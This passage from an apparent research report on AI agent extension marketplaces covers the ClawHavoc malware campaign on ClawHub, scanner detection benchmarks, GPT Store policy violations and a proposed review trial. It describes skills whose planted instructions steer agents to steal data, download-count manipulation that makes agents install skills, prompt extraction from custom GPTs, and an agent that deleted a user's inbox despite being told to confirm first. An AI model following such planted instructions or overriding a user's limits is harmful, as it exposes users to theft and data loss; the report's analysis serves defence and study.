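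Legislators could exempt small marketplaces. Warner's draft applies to platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, a threshold that would probably exclude every volunteer registry. A lower threshold would invite evasion. Heim and colleagues note that criminals split large bank transfers into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and marketplace operators could do something similar. A Claude Code marketplace is only a catalogue file, so one operator could divide a large catalogue into ten small ones.

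Identity checks also burden developers who have good reasons to hide their names, such as a security researcher whose work embarrasses a powerful company. A cryptographic signature can show that the same person published every version without revealing who that person is. This would protect users from an impostor who did not have the signing key, but it would not help the police find a thief, and a banned publisher could return with a new key. A registry could accept pseudonyms for extensions with narrow permissions and require a verified name for those that can send email or move money.

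Publishers who dislike the rules can also leave. Heim and colleagues fear that strict rules in one country will drive AI developers to another, and they want governments to coordinate. Skill publishers can move far more easily than AI developers because they only need somewhere to host a folder. DeepSeek's users already install plugins from GitHub and npm.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a rule cuts the share of malicious extensions in regulated marketplaces to a quarter of its former level, but a fraction $s$ of all installations moves to unregulated channels where that share is three times its former level. All of these numbers are invented. The rule reduces the total number of malicious installations only if

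$$\tfrac{1}{4}(1-s) + 3s < 1,$$

which means that $s$ must stay below about 27 per cent. The bookkeeper would probably stay if she had only to sign her releases and list the folders her sorter needs. If she had to send in her passport and wait a month for a licence, she might put the sorter on npm instead.

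## What harm distribution has done

The calculation above used invented shares of malicious extensions. Researchers measured the real share on ClawHub several times in 2026, and their results ranged from about 17 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Malicious extensions are the best-documented harm from agent marketplaces. There is less evidence about honest agents that make mistakes, buyers who misuse agents, and agents that cause harm when they interact.

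### A weekend on ClawHub

*ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026, two days before OpenClaw took its present name. The skill posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. A handful more followed. Then, starting on 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from the account hightower6eu. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc (Koi, 2026).

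Most of the skills used the same trick, which targeted the user more than the agent. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) analyzes one of them, a skill called "Yahoo Finance". Its instructions told the user to install a helper program first. Windows users had to download a ZIP file, open it with the password "openclaw" and run the program inside. Mac users had to run a script that fetched a program from the attackers' server. The skill itself contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Koi explains that the password kept automated scanners from reading the ZIP file's contents.

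On a Mac, the helper program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. Antiy found that it showed a fake prompt for the user's system password. It then collected saved passwords, browser cookies, Telegram chats, documents and the keys developers use to log in to other computers. It could also take the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

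Six of the skills in Koi's first count worked differently. One posed as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys for paid AI services, and sent the contents to an attacker. Two others could search Polymarket, but a command hidden around line 180 of the code gave an attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search.

The disguises suggest that the attackers mostly wanted cryptocurrency. Of the 335 skills in the main campaign, 111 claimed to be wallets, wallet trackers or similar tools. Another 57 offered to summarise or download YouTube videos, and 29 had names such as "clawhubb" that would catch people who mistyped "clawhub". The attackers also published near-identical copies in bulk. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 28 versions of one fake automatic updater, each with different random characters after its name.

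To publish these skills, the attackers needed only a GitHub account at least a week old. A typical skill came with 500 to 700 lines of convincing documentation, which Antiy suspects an AI model wrote. The attackers made little effort to hide. OpenSourceMalware's team found its first malicious skill within minutes of looking, and many of the harmful instructions were in plain text in the first paragraph.

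It is less clear whose accounts the attackers used. Antiy describes people who registered as ClawHub developers to publish malware. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) describes twelve compromised accounts, and PolySwarm, another security company, thinks some of them may originally have belonged to other people. This matters for the identity rules that some proposals favour, because a longer waiting period would have delayed attackers who opened new accounts but not those who had stolen old ones.

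Alex, an OpenClaw agent that the researcher Oren Yomtov had set up to help him, narrates Koi's account of the discovery. According to the post, Alex asked who was vetting the skills it installed, and the two then audited every skill on ClawHub, with Yomtov checking each finding. The post also advertises Koi's own skill for checking other skills. OpenSourceMalware independently found the same campaign around the same time. Antiy credits Koi with the first disclosure, while *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) credits OpenSourceMalware with documenting the first such campaign.

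### Five counts that do not match

The published counts differ mainly because researchers looked on different dates and counted different things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk confirmed malicious skills by hand. The largest of these studies, *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used a snapshot taken in April.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What the researchers counted | Malicious | Share |
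|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | Malicious skills in an audit of the whole marketplace | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | Skills they had time to confirm by hand | 76 of 3,984 | At least 1.9% |
| Antiy | 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 | No clear total to divide by |
| Koi | 16 February | All malicious skills found so far, as the marketplace grew | 824 of over 10,700 | About 7.7% |
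| Zhao and colleagues | 20 April | Skills flagged by a program and then confirmed by people | 627 of 66,157 | 0.9% |

Koi's two figures are the easiest to reconcile. The danger grew, as the number of malicious skills more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share fell because the marketplace nearly quadrupled in size. The second percentage is rough, because Koi's count of 824 malicious skills presumably includes some that ClawHub had already removed.

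Antiy counted 1,184 packages from twelve accounts. This figure is probably the source of the "nearly 1,200" mentioned earlier. It includes removed packages, so dividing it by the 3,498 skills left on ClawHub after the clean-up would not give a meaningful percentage.

Sources disagree most about the number of skills from the account hightower6eu. VirusTotal had counted 314 by 2 February and said the number was still growing. OpenSourceMalware counted 354, as did Zhao and colleagues. Antiy's timeline also gives 354, but its table gives 677, or 57 per cent of its total. For the second-largest account, Antiy's table gives 390 packages and the April study gives 198 skills. Both of the table's figures are nearly double the others, so Antiy may have counted several versions or copies of the same skill. If so, its 1,184 packages represent roughly 670 different skills, which is between Koi's counts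 of 341 and 824. This is a guess, but it would explain most of the disagreement.

The figure of 76 is low because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues ran out of time to review all 534 skills in which their scanner found at least one critical problem. They also separated malicious skills from vulnerable ones, whose publishers may have meant no harm. Other counts may have drawn that line elsewhere. According to Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender estimated that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks were malicious. That is the highest estimate, but it covers only the skills Bitdefender chose to analyse.

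All of these companies sell security products, and the April study promoted its own detection program, which is a reason for some caution about the totals. But several teams independently found the same accounts and malware, so there is little doubt that the campaign happened and was large.

### Did ClawHub become twelve times safer?

Zhao and colleagues' program flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 skills in the April snapshot. They ran the flagged skills in isolated environments with fake files and keys, recorded what happened, and reviewed the evidence by hand. They confirmed that 627 were malicious, just under 1 per cent of the snapshot. The difference between this rate and Koi's 12 per cent does not necessarily mean that ClawHub had become much safer.

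But growth alone would have produced most of that fall. Koi measured the marketplace on the weekend when attackers were flooding it, and by April it had 23 times as many skills. If ClawHub had removed none of Koi's 341 malicious skills and attackers had added no more, the rate would have been

$$\frac{341}{66{,}157} \approx 0.5\%.$$

The April study also seems to have counted much of the February attack again. Hightower6eu and the second-largest account, both of which appear in Antiy's list, supplied 552 of the 627 confirmed skills, or 88 per cent. Yet OpenSourceMalware had reported in early February that hightower6eu's account was gone from ClawHub, while most of the malicious skills remained in the project's public GitHub repository. The April snapshot may therefore include skills that an ordinary ClawHub user could no longer find. Without those two accounts, the rate is

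$$\frac{627-552}{66{,}157-552} = \frac{75}{65{,}605} \approx 0.11\%,$$

or about one skill in 900. This could be a better estimate of what people faced in April, and it would mean a larger improvement than the headline figures suggest. Or it could be too low, because a program that looks for known kinds of attack will miss unfamiliar ones.

Attackers also changed their methods. ClawHub began scanning all skills with VirusTotal in February, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). OpenSourceMalware then found skills that sent people to a polished external website for the malware. PolySwarm describes attackers who posted harmful instructions in the comments on skill pages. Attackers can use such comments to rob people who use a legitimate skill, and counts of malicious skills would not include these attacks.

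The largest campaign by reported installations took place on another marketplace, skills.sh. A malicious skill there received more than 1.7 million installations throughout July 2026, according to the security company Zenity, whose findings Li, Wu and colleagues summarise. It stole cloud passwords and access keys from developers' computers and from the automated machines that build and test software. These machines may install the same package many times a day, so the number of victims is probably far lower than the number of installations.

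Li, Wu and colleagues examine seven documented security incidents involving skills. Only ClawHavoc and the July campaign were large criminal operations. The others were demonstrations or flaws that researchers disclosed. In a June demonstration, researchers at Air Security advertised a skill to designers and marketers on Instagram and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The skill's instructions directed agents to read a web page whose contents the researchers could change later. The test shows how many people a thief could reach through ordinary advertising, but the 26,000 agents were not victims of crime.

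### Honest agents, lost email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, reported the best-known agent error that did not involve a thief or malicious extension. She wrote that OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

Her case shows a weakness of using written instructions to limit an agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists losing track of a task over a long stretch of text as a known weakness of language models. An instruction to ask first is part of that text, so the model may lose track of it too. A harness that blocks deletions until the user clicks to confirm does not rely on the model to follow the instruction, though the user still has to read the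 confirmation prompt.

We can't tell from one inbox how often this happens. Yue noticed quickly and was willing to tell the public about an embarrassing accident. A bookkeeper whose agent had deleted her clients' records might tell only her clients and perhaps a lawyer. Less visible errors may never be reported. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best at programming partly because programming mistakes show up quickly. If the expense sorter files a family holiday under "business travel", the program does not crash, and the user may not learn of the mistake until the tax office raises it.

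Honest publishers also release unsafe skills by mistake. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found passwords or access keys written directly into 34 ClawHub skills. Malicious publishers had planted some of them, while other developers had apparently exposed their own keys by accident. VirusTotal likewise found many skills that were dangerous only because of careless programming. Neither group of researchers measured how many people lost anything because of these weaknesses.

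Predictions of mass error, including the 15 serious errors a day calculated earlier, therefore rest on assumed rates. Some agents have already deleted things their users wanted to keep, as predicted. To find out how often this happens, a harness maker could record when users reverse an agent's action or restore a deleted file, and publish the totals. Those records would miss errors nobody notices, but they would be much better than anecdotes.

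### When the buyer is the problem

A buyer can also misuse an agent that works as its publisher intended. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then demand payment. Claude Code is an ordinary commercial product, and the criminal did not need a special version from a hidden marketplace.

Altered models show more clearly what distribution adds. Marketplaces let people with no technical skill get things they could not have made themselves, such as Civitai's models of real people, the fake-nude program DeepNude and the disguised apps that led to Apple's October 2026 rule.

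Removing a harmful model from the popular hubs can still achieve less than it seems to, because anyone with open weights and enough skill can alter a model themselves. Criminals also have their own suppliers, as the price list for Atomic Stealer shows. Removal mostly stops casual users. This may prevent a great deal of harm from sexual deepfakes, since a schoolboy who wants a fake nude of a classmate is unlikely to train a model, but professional extortionists will be harder to deter.

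The most serious misuse is still mainly a prediction. OpenAI restricts Astra's strongest cyber functions because of what the model can do in tests, so the restrictions are not evidence that customers have already caused a catastrophe with it.

### Agents that meet other agents

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia sort the risks from interacting agents by who governs the agents. In the simplest case, one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs several to process claims. In the second, several organisations let their agents work together under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A company can switch off the whole system in the first case, but only its own agent in the third.

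An agent from an open registry can easily end up in the third case. The bookkeeper's expense sorter might message a supplier's billing agent, which might take instructions from a skill unknown to both the bookkeeper and the supplier. The failures that Reid and colleagues consider include agents that coordinate in ways their monitors cannot read, and populations of agents that copy themselves or take over shared infrastructure.

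There is very little evidence that marketplace agents have caused such failures. Li, Wu and colleagues sort the threats from skills into seven categories, and their seven incidents include examples of all but one, an attack that spreads from agent to agent. Other researchers have described how such an attack could work, with each compromised agent putting harmful instructions into its messages to the next. The swarm that researchers blamed for the attack on RubyGems is closer to the prediction, but those agents belonged to OpenAI and had not come from a marketplace.

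In March 2026, researchers at Silverfort found that anyone could raise a ClawHub skill's download count without logging in. According to Tencent, the researchers pushed a test skill to the top of the rankings, and OpenClaw agents that chose their own tools favoured the skills with the most downloads. Fake downloads can therefore start a loop without any user making a mistake. They lead some agents to install a skill, which raises its count and leads more agents to install it.

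The other danger is that many agents take instructions from one source. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, published a skill that runs every few hours and has the agent download the site's instructions if they have changed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned that this let the site's operator hijack all 1.5 million of its users. They did not report that the operator had done so. But anyone who stole the operator's password would gain the same power, and any harmful instructions they posted would reach all the agents within hours.

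### Victims per installation

Knowing the number of people harmed per installation would help compare agent marketplaces with other ways of getting software. No source gives this figure for ClawHavoc, and the counts of people harmed and of installations are both doubtful.

Installation counts are the easier figures to find. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads of packages from the account hightower6eu. Antiy counted another 14,285 for the 60 packages from a different account that were still available on 5 February. Tencent reports a total of 247,693 installations and says the attackers stole $2.3 million in cryptocurrency, but it names no source for either figure. Download counts can also be too high, because attackers could inflate them, or too low, because ClawHub's figures would not include copies taken from GitHub.

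The number of victims is harder to find because downloading a skill was only the first step. The user then had to follow the fake instructions, and the stolen passwords or wallets had to be worth something. Careful users might have stopped when a finance skill required an unknown program, but others might have lost everything without ever connecting the loss to ClawHub.

There is better evidence for an older case. Check Point Research investigated a fake cryptocurrency wallet app that stayed on Google Play, a reviewed store, for more than five months in 2024. People downloaded it over 10,000 times, and it stole over $70,000 from more than 150 of them. That is about 15 victims per 1,000 downloads and $7 per download. Tencent's figures for ClawHavoc imply about $9 per installation, so they are not absurd, but the similarity does not confirm them. One fake wallet app is also a poor guide to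 hundreds of skills with different disguises.

Even a reliable figure would not show how much of the harm the marketplace added. ClawHavoc relied very little on the abilities of AI models. It mainly persuaded people to run ordinary malware, which would have worked on a computer with no agent. The attackers kept that malware on other sites and did not need ClawHub to reach OpenClaw's users. In the same week, Intel 471, a company that tracks cybercrime, found a fake OpenClaw website offering malware. It later found an advertisement on X, viewed more than a million times, that promoted another supposed AI agent as part of a second malware campaign.

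ClawHub gave the attackers free listings, a search page used by likely victims and the appearance of belonging to a trusted project. They published hundreds of skills there before moving on to comments and outside websites, which suggests that they found the marketplace cheaper or more effective than those alternatives. If so, some of the people they robbed through ClawHub would not have been robbed without it, though nobody has estimated how many.

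The marketplace's role was different in the other harms. Yue's inbox would have been in the same danger without ClawHub, because the agent and its access to her email were enough. A hub that offers ready-made models for sexual deepfakes probably adds a great deal of harm, since most of its users could not build such a model. When agents choose their own extensions by popularity, the marketplace's ranking helps determine what they install, so a false download count can cause harm that neither the model nor the extension could cause alone.

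## Does review find harmful extensions?

ClawHub started scanning every skill for malware only after the ClawHavoc campaign. Researchers have since tested its scanners, and more than a dozen others, on thousands of skills. The scanners recognise familiar malware fairly well but do worse on harmful instructions in ordinary English. The tools that catch most of these instructions also flag a great many harmless skills.

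### What a reviewer can examine

The table shows what four common checks might find in a malicious version of the expense sorter.

| Check | What the reviewer examines | What it might find | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware | Files and web addresses, compared with those that security companies already know | A bundled program that steals passwords | New malware, and anything written as prose |
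| Code patterns | Risky commands in the scripts | A script that reads stored access keys | Whether the sorter has a good reason to read them |
| Requested access | The files, accounts and powers the extension asks for | A request to send email, which a sorter does not need | What the sorter does with access it does need |
| Instructions | The text the agent will follow | A line telling the agent to send statements elsewhere | How a particular agent will respond to that line |

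Instructions are the hardest part of a skill to judge. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) separates harm in a skill's code from harm in its text, which the agent reads and follows. A line such as "send a copy of each statement to this address" has no effect until an agent follows it. It is a useful feature if the address belongs to the user's accountant, but theft if it belongs to a stranger. A reviewer therefore has to know what the skill is for and whose address it is.

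In many skills, reviewers have little to inspect besides the instructions. Of the 11,497 software-engineering skills that Cao and colleagues analysed, 63.8 per cent consisted of instructions alone, and only 13.6 per cent were mainly scripts or other executable software.

### ClawHub's checks since the attack

By the end of May 2026, ClawHub was running three scanners on nearly every skill: VirusTotal, the static analysis, and SkillSpector. SkillSpector, made by the chip company NVIDIA, uses fixed rules and a language model to judge a skill's instructions and the powers it declares.

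According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a program called ClawScan then gives the three results to another language model, along with information about the skill's origin and moderation history. That model labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub also planned a cryptographic signature for skills that pass, but had not yet introduced it.

In June, Cao and colleagues found five more checks on the skill pages, all made by a language model. They cover whether a skill's powers match its stated purpose, whether its instructions keep to that purpose, how it installs itself, which passwords and keys it requires, and whether it tries to stay active or gain privileges it does not need. Among software-engineering skills, 68 per cent got an "OK" for installation. Only 23 per cent got an "OK" for keeping their instructions within their purpose, while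 24 per cent raised a concern and the rest received a milder note. Most of these publishers are probably careless rather than criminal, because "fix whatever is broken" is quicker to type than a list of permitted repairs.

### When the scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, more than half. All three flagged only 468, and 82 per cent of the flagged skills had a flag from just one scanner.

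Some of this disagreement arises because the scanners flag very different numbers of skills. SkillSpector flagged 49 per cent of all skills, so most of its flags could not match those of scanners that flag 7 or 8 per cent. It did flag 79 per cent of the skills that the static analysis flagged. VirusTotal and the static analysis can be compared more fairly because they flagged similar numbers, 5,225 and 4,434. Only 586 skills were flagged by both, and chance alone would have produced about 343, so these two scanners do find different things.

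The next table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills that received each verdict.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Blocking a skill only when both SkillSpector and VirusTotal flag it might reduce false alarms, but it would have let through at least 192 of the 206 malicious skills, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them.

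These percentages are not detection rates, because the published labels are ClawScan's own. Its model also sees the scanner results before it decides, so some of the link between VirusTotal and the "malicious" label is built in. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were assessing their employers' products, though the results don't make those products look good.

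The "suspicious" label causes the biggest practical problem. One skill that controls a television was labeled suspicious because its publisher, a known OpenClaw maintainer, had not clearly disclosed every way of sending it commands. Another skill, which copies meeting notes to the user's computer, received a clean verdict despite a SkillSpector risk score of 100, because its publisher was open about what it did. Both decisions make sense to someone who reads the explanations, but a user who sees a warning on more than one skill in three will probably stop reading them.

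Other studies found different rates of disagreement between scanners. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered, or 38 per cent. Cao and colleagues looked only at software-engineering skills, in late June. VirusTotal and SkillSpector both flagged 19.6 per cent of them, VirusTotal alone flagged 11.4 per cent and SkillSpector alone flagged 17.3 per cent. The two scanners agreed on about 40 per cent of the skills that either one flagged, compared with 9 per cent in the May data. Programming tools run more commands than most skills, and ClawHub had updated its checks by then. Either could explain the difference, so a disagreement rate measured in one month may not hold in later months.

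### MalSkillBench

To measure detection, researchers need skills they already know to be malicious or harmless. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from the wild, recovering some from old copies after their removal. Two researchers reviewed each of these by hand. A language model wrote another 3,214, and the remaining 27 came from scanner makers' own tests.

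The team ran every generated skill in a closed environment and kept it only if the evidence supported its label. For a harmful script, the evidence was usually a record of the harm in the computer's activity logs. A skill with harmful instructions could also qualify if the agent recognised them as harmful and refused to follow them. The benchmark therefore includes some attacks that failed against that agent.

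The researchers tested nine tools designed for skills, some of them in two modes. The table gives five of the twelve results.

| Scanner | Share of all 3,944 malicious skills caught | Share of the 703 real-world skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
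| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

VirusTotal scores poorly on the full benchmark but well on the real-world skills, because 609 of those 703 skills delivered malware and two accounts had published 81 per cent of the set. It caught 99.3 per cent of the skills that delivered malware, but only three of the 33 that mainly stole passwords or keys. In February, no antivirus engine had flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill, so VirusTotal's later score presumably also reflects what security companies learned from a famous campaign.

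The count of four false alarms also makes VirusTotal look better than it should, because Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from the most downloaded ones that had passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal.

Guo and colleagues name Cisco's scanner and VirusTotal as the leaders on real-world skills, but their results by type of attack imply that Sentry's scanner caught at least 648 of the 703 skills, more than VirusTotal did. VirusTotal's and Snyk's results depend heavily on which skills are tested, while the best tools that use language models did well on both test sets.

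Most of those tools were still less reliable when the harm was in the instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2 per cent of attacks carried in code and 74.8 per cent of those carried in text. Cisco's scanner caught 96.5 and 83.1 per cent respectively. When the instructions told the agent to slip biased or false content into its answers, each tool caught only about a third of the attacks. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6 per cent of the text attacks, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills, partly because harmless skills also install programs, run commands and ask for access keys.

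A high catch rate means little without the number of false alarms. Guo and colleagues also tried 11 tools built for other purposes, such as finding malicious code packages. One of them, Attention Tracker, flagged every malicious skill in the benchmark, but it also flagged all 4,000 harmless ones.

### Seventy-eight skills and a perfect score

A smaller test from June 2026 makes ClawHub's own checks look worse. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) used 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones from ClawHub. According to its category results, ClawScan flagged 29 of the 78 malicious skills and VirusTotal flagged 15. ClawScan missed 14 of the 27 skills that could run unintended commands, 16 of the 19 that could make an agent follow planted instructions, and eight of the nine that could corrupt its stored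 memory.

The researchers' own system flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 harmless ones. It has a language model read each skill, then runs some of the suspicious ones in a closed environment. But 22 harmless skills are far too few to show that the system rarely raises false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 13 per cent of harmless skills would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 22.

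The share of skills that the system called vulnerable also depended on the language model, ranging from 35 to 95 per cent across the four tested. If those runs covered all 100 skills, the system must have flagged at least 17 harmless ones to reach 95 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect score. Some of the categories, such as unsafe file handling, could describe careless work as easily as crime.

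One of their case studies is more useful than the scores. VirusTotal and ClawHub's scanner had both flagged as suspicious a skill that offered to install updates. The researchers installed it in a test environment and asked the agent a routine question about versions. The agent then tried to install an unrelated trading program without asking for confirmation, and failed only because it lacked administrator rights. The scanners' warnings never reached the harness. A harness could prevent this by looking up a skill's current verdict and pausing before it runs anything suspicious.

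The security firm AIR says it made a harmless fake skill and that every scanner it tried in June passed it (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

### Five false alarms for every real one

Even a scanner that is usually right can be wrong in most of its alerts when malicious skills are rare. The April study of ClawHub covered 66,157 skills, of which about 1 per cent were malicious, or roughly 662 malicious skills and 65,495 harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a scanner catches 95 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. It would correctly flag about 629 skills and wrongly flag about 3,275.

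The scanner would catch about 629 of the malicious skills and miss 33. It would also flag about 3,275 harmless ones. The share of its alerts that were right would be

$$\frac{629}{629 + 3{,}275} \approx 16\%.$$

At half an hour per alert, one person would need about 1,950 hours, or just over a working year, to review all 3,904 alerts. Five in six of the alerts were harmless, so the reviewer might start to expect the next one to be harmless too. If tired reviewers wrongly cleared one in ten of the malicious skills that the scanner had caught, another 63 would get through, nearly twice as many as the scanner missed.

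Reviewing becomes harder as malicious skills become rarer in a registry. Without the two largest malicious accounts, the April rate was about 0.11 per cent. At that rate, only one in 49 alerts from the same scanner would be correct. A reviewer who handled 16 alerts a day would typically see one malicious skill every three days.

Real scanners strike different balances between false alarms and missed malicious skills. If 1 per cent of the skills in the April snapshot were malicious, Sentry, at its MalSkillBench rates, would raise around 15,300 false alarms and miss 11 malicious skills. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious design on 1,650 skill files, of which 9.1 per cent were malicious. The tool wrongly flagged 1.13 per cent of the harmless files, compared with 17.4 and 50.4 per cent for two existing tools, but it caught only 76.9 per cent of the malicious ones.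 On the April snapshot, under the same 1 per cent assumption, it would flag about 740 harmless skills and miss about 153 malicious ones. About 41 per cent of its alerts would be correct, and a human team could manage them much more easily than Sentry's.

Neither set of rates will necessarily hold in a working marketplace. Yang and colleagues assume that attackers do not know the tool is in use, but attackers would soon find out if a large registry adopted it.

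The operator can also choose which skills a person reviews. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's skills received 47 per cent of all downloads. Spending half an hour on each of those roughly 6,600 skills would take about 3,300 hours and cover nearly half of all downloads. The remaining skills would get no human review, and an attacker can inflate download counts. User reports are unlikely to make up for this, since 78 per cent of skills had no stars and no comments.

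### What OpenAI's store let through

OpenAI used automated and manual checks before listing custom GPTs in the GPT Store. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested 782 of these GPTs against OpenAI's policies. A program wrote prompts to suit each GPT's description, sent them and used a language model to judge the answers. The model's judgements closely matched those of people on a set of test answers. The study found that 58.7 per cent of the GPTs gave at least one answer that broke the policies.

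The researchers chose three areas that OpenAI's policies specifically address (romance, cybersecurity and academic work), so the figure is not the share of the whole store that broke the rules. One bad answer was also enough for a GPT to fail, so the result depends heavily on how many prompts the tester uses. For example, if a hypothetical GPT broke the rules in one answer out of 20, 10 prompts would expose it about 40 per cent of the time, and 50 prompts about 92 per cent.

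Some of the failures were easy to spot. A search for "girlfriend" brought up GPTs that offered romantic companionship, which OpenAI's policies banned. A reviewer could have rejected many of these from their names, so the problem here was enforcement rather than detection. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026), the findings led to the removal of some GPTs.

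Rodriguez and colleagues traced most violations to the underlying models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and found that customisation tended to worsen existing weaknesses. Rejecting a custom GPT achieves little if ordinary ChatGPT gives the same answer. OpenAI could fix such a weakness for every GPT at once by changing the model, but a store that listed agents built on other companies' models could only reject the agents or complain to those companies.

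Ogundoyin (2025) studied how easily people can manipulate 14,904 custom GPTs. Role-playing worked on 96.5 per cent of them, and 92.2 per cent could reveal their hidden instructions. These weaknesses don't prove that the makers broke any rules, and a store that rejected every GPT with one would reject almost all of them.

### After approval

An extension can change after a reviewer approves it, for example when its publisher releases an update or alters an online service the extension uses. This problem predates language-model agents. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after approval.

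ClawHub can check updates, and for most skills this would add little work. Cao and colleagues found that most of the software-engineering skills on ClawHub had stopped changing after their first release, although one had reached 72 versions. Reviewing every version of that skill in full, at half an hour each, would take 36 hours. Some frequently updated skills had hardly changed between releases, so a store could compare each version with the last and ask a person to look only at meaningful changes, such as a new web address or a request for more access. A store cannot make the same comparison for a service that runs on someone else's computer. That is one reason to combine review with runtime containment, which still applies after an extension has changed.

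An approved skill may also become risky when installed with another approved skill. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) studies what pairs of skills can do together, using 1,520 skills from ClawHub. Those skills form about 1.15 million pairs, and the skills in the April snapshot would form about 2.2 billion, too many for any marketplace to have people review. But someone with ten skills has only 45 pairs, so the harness on that person's computer could check those.

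Rejected skills can also return. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw publishers re-upload the same malicious skill under new names or accounts. Scanners can easily find exact copies. Checking the publisher helps less. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that nobody could have told the twelve ClawHavoc accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

### A fair trial

Review before listing is useful against known malware, copies of banned items and extensions that openly break the rules. It cannot guarantee that every agent will follow an extension's instructions safely, or that the extension won't change later. None of these studies shows how much harm a reviewed store prevents compared with an open registry.

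Comparing ChatGPT's app directory with ClawHub would not show whether review finds harmful extensions, because the two serve different agents with different limits, and attackers can choose the easier target. A trial inside one marketplace would be better, and DeepSeek could run one when its official marketplace opens.

DeepSeek would randomly assign new publishers to one of two routes. Both would use the same automated scan to block known malware. Extensions that passed would appear immediately on the open route, but would also need a person's approval on the reviewed route. The harness, default permissions and ranking would be identical, so they could not cause a difference in harm.

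Assigning publishers, rather than individual extensions, to routes would keep everything from one account on the same route. After 90 days, independent researchers would examine random samples from both routes without knowing which route each extension had taken. They would count harmful installations per 100,000 and record delays, harmless extensions that reviewers rejected, and honest publishers who gave up. These other measures matter because a store that prevented a few thefts by rejecting half its useful extensions would not clearly be better.

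Attackers might open new accounts until one was assigned to the open route. DeepSeek could make this harder by holding every extension for the same few days, so that publishers could not easily tell which route they were on. But this would remove immediate listing, one of the benefits of an open registry.

The trial's size depends on how common malicious extensions are. If 1 per cent on the open route were malicious and review halved that, about 4,700 extensions on each route would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rate were 0.11 per cent, each route would need about 43,000. Guo and colleagues cite a rate of over 500 submissions a day on major platforms, which would provide enough extensions for the smaller trial in under three weeks and for the larger one in about six months. These are minimum sizes because the calculation treats each extension as independent,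 whereas one account published hundreds of malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign. An account like that on the open route could determine the result by itself, so the researchers should also publish the figures without the largest account.

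## Is alignment keeping pace with deployment?

A store can reject a bad extension, but it can't change the underlying model. Even an expense-sorting extension with no malicious code may end up reading the user's tax returns if the agent running it goes beyond its task. How often this happens depends partly on alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend.

Deployment is easy to count in users or tasks, but alignment has no such unit. People who disagree about whether it is keeping pace may therefore be measuring different things: how often an agent oversteps in a single task, whether it still respects its limits after weeks of work, or how many developers publish safety tests. By OpenAI's own figures, its models improved a great deal on single tasks in 2026, but its results for long jobs are less reassuring. Most agent developers publish little about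 safety, and models under test attacked real organisations that same year.

### Half the failures, six times the users

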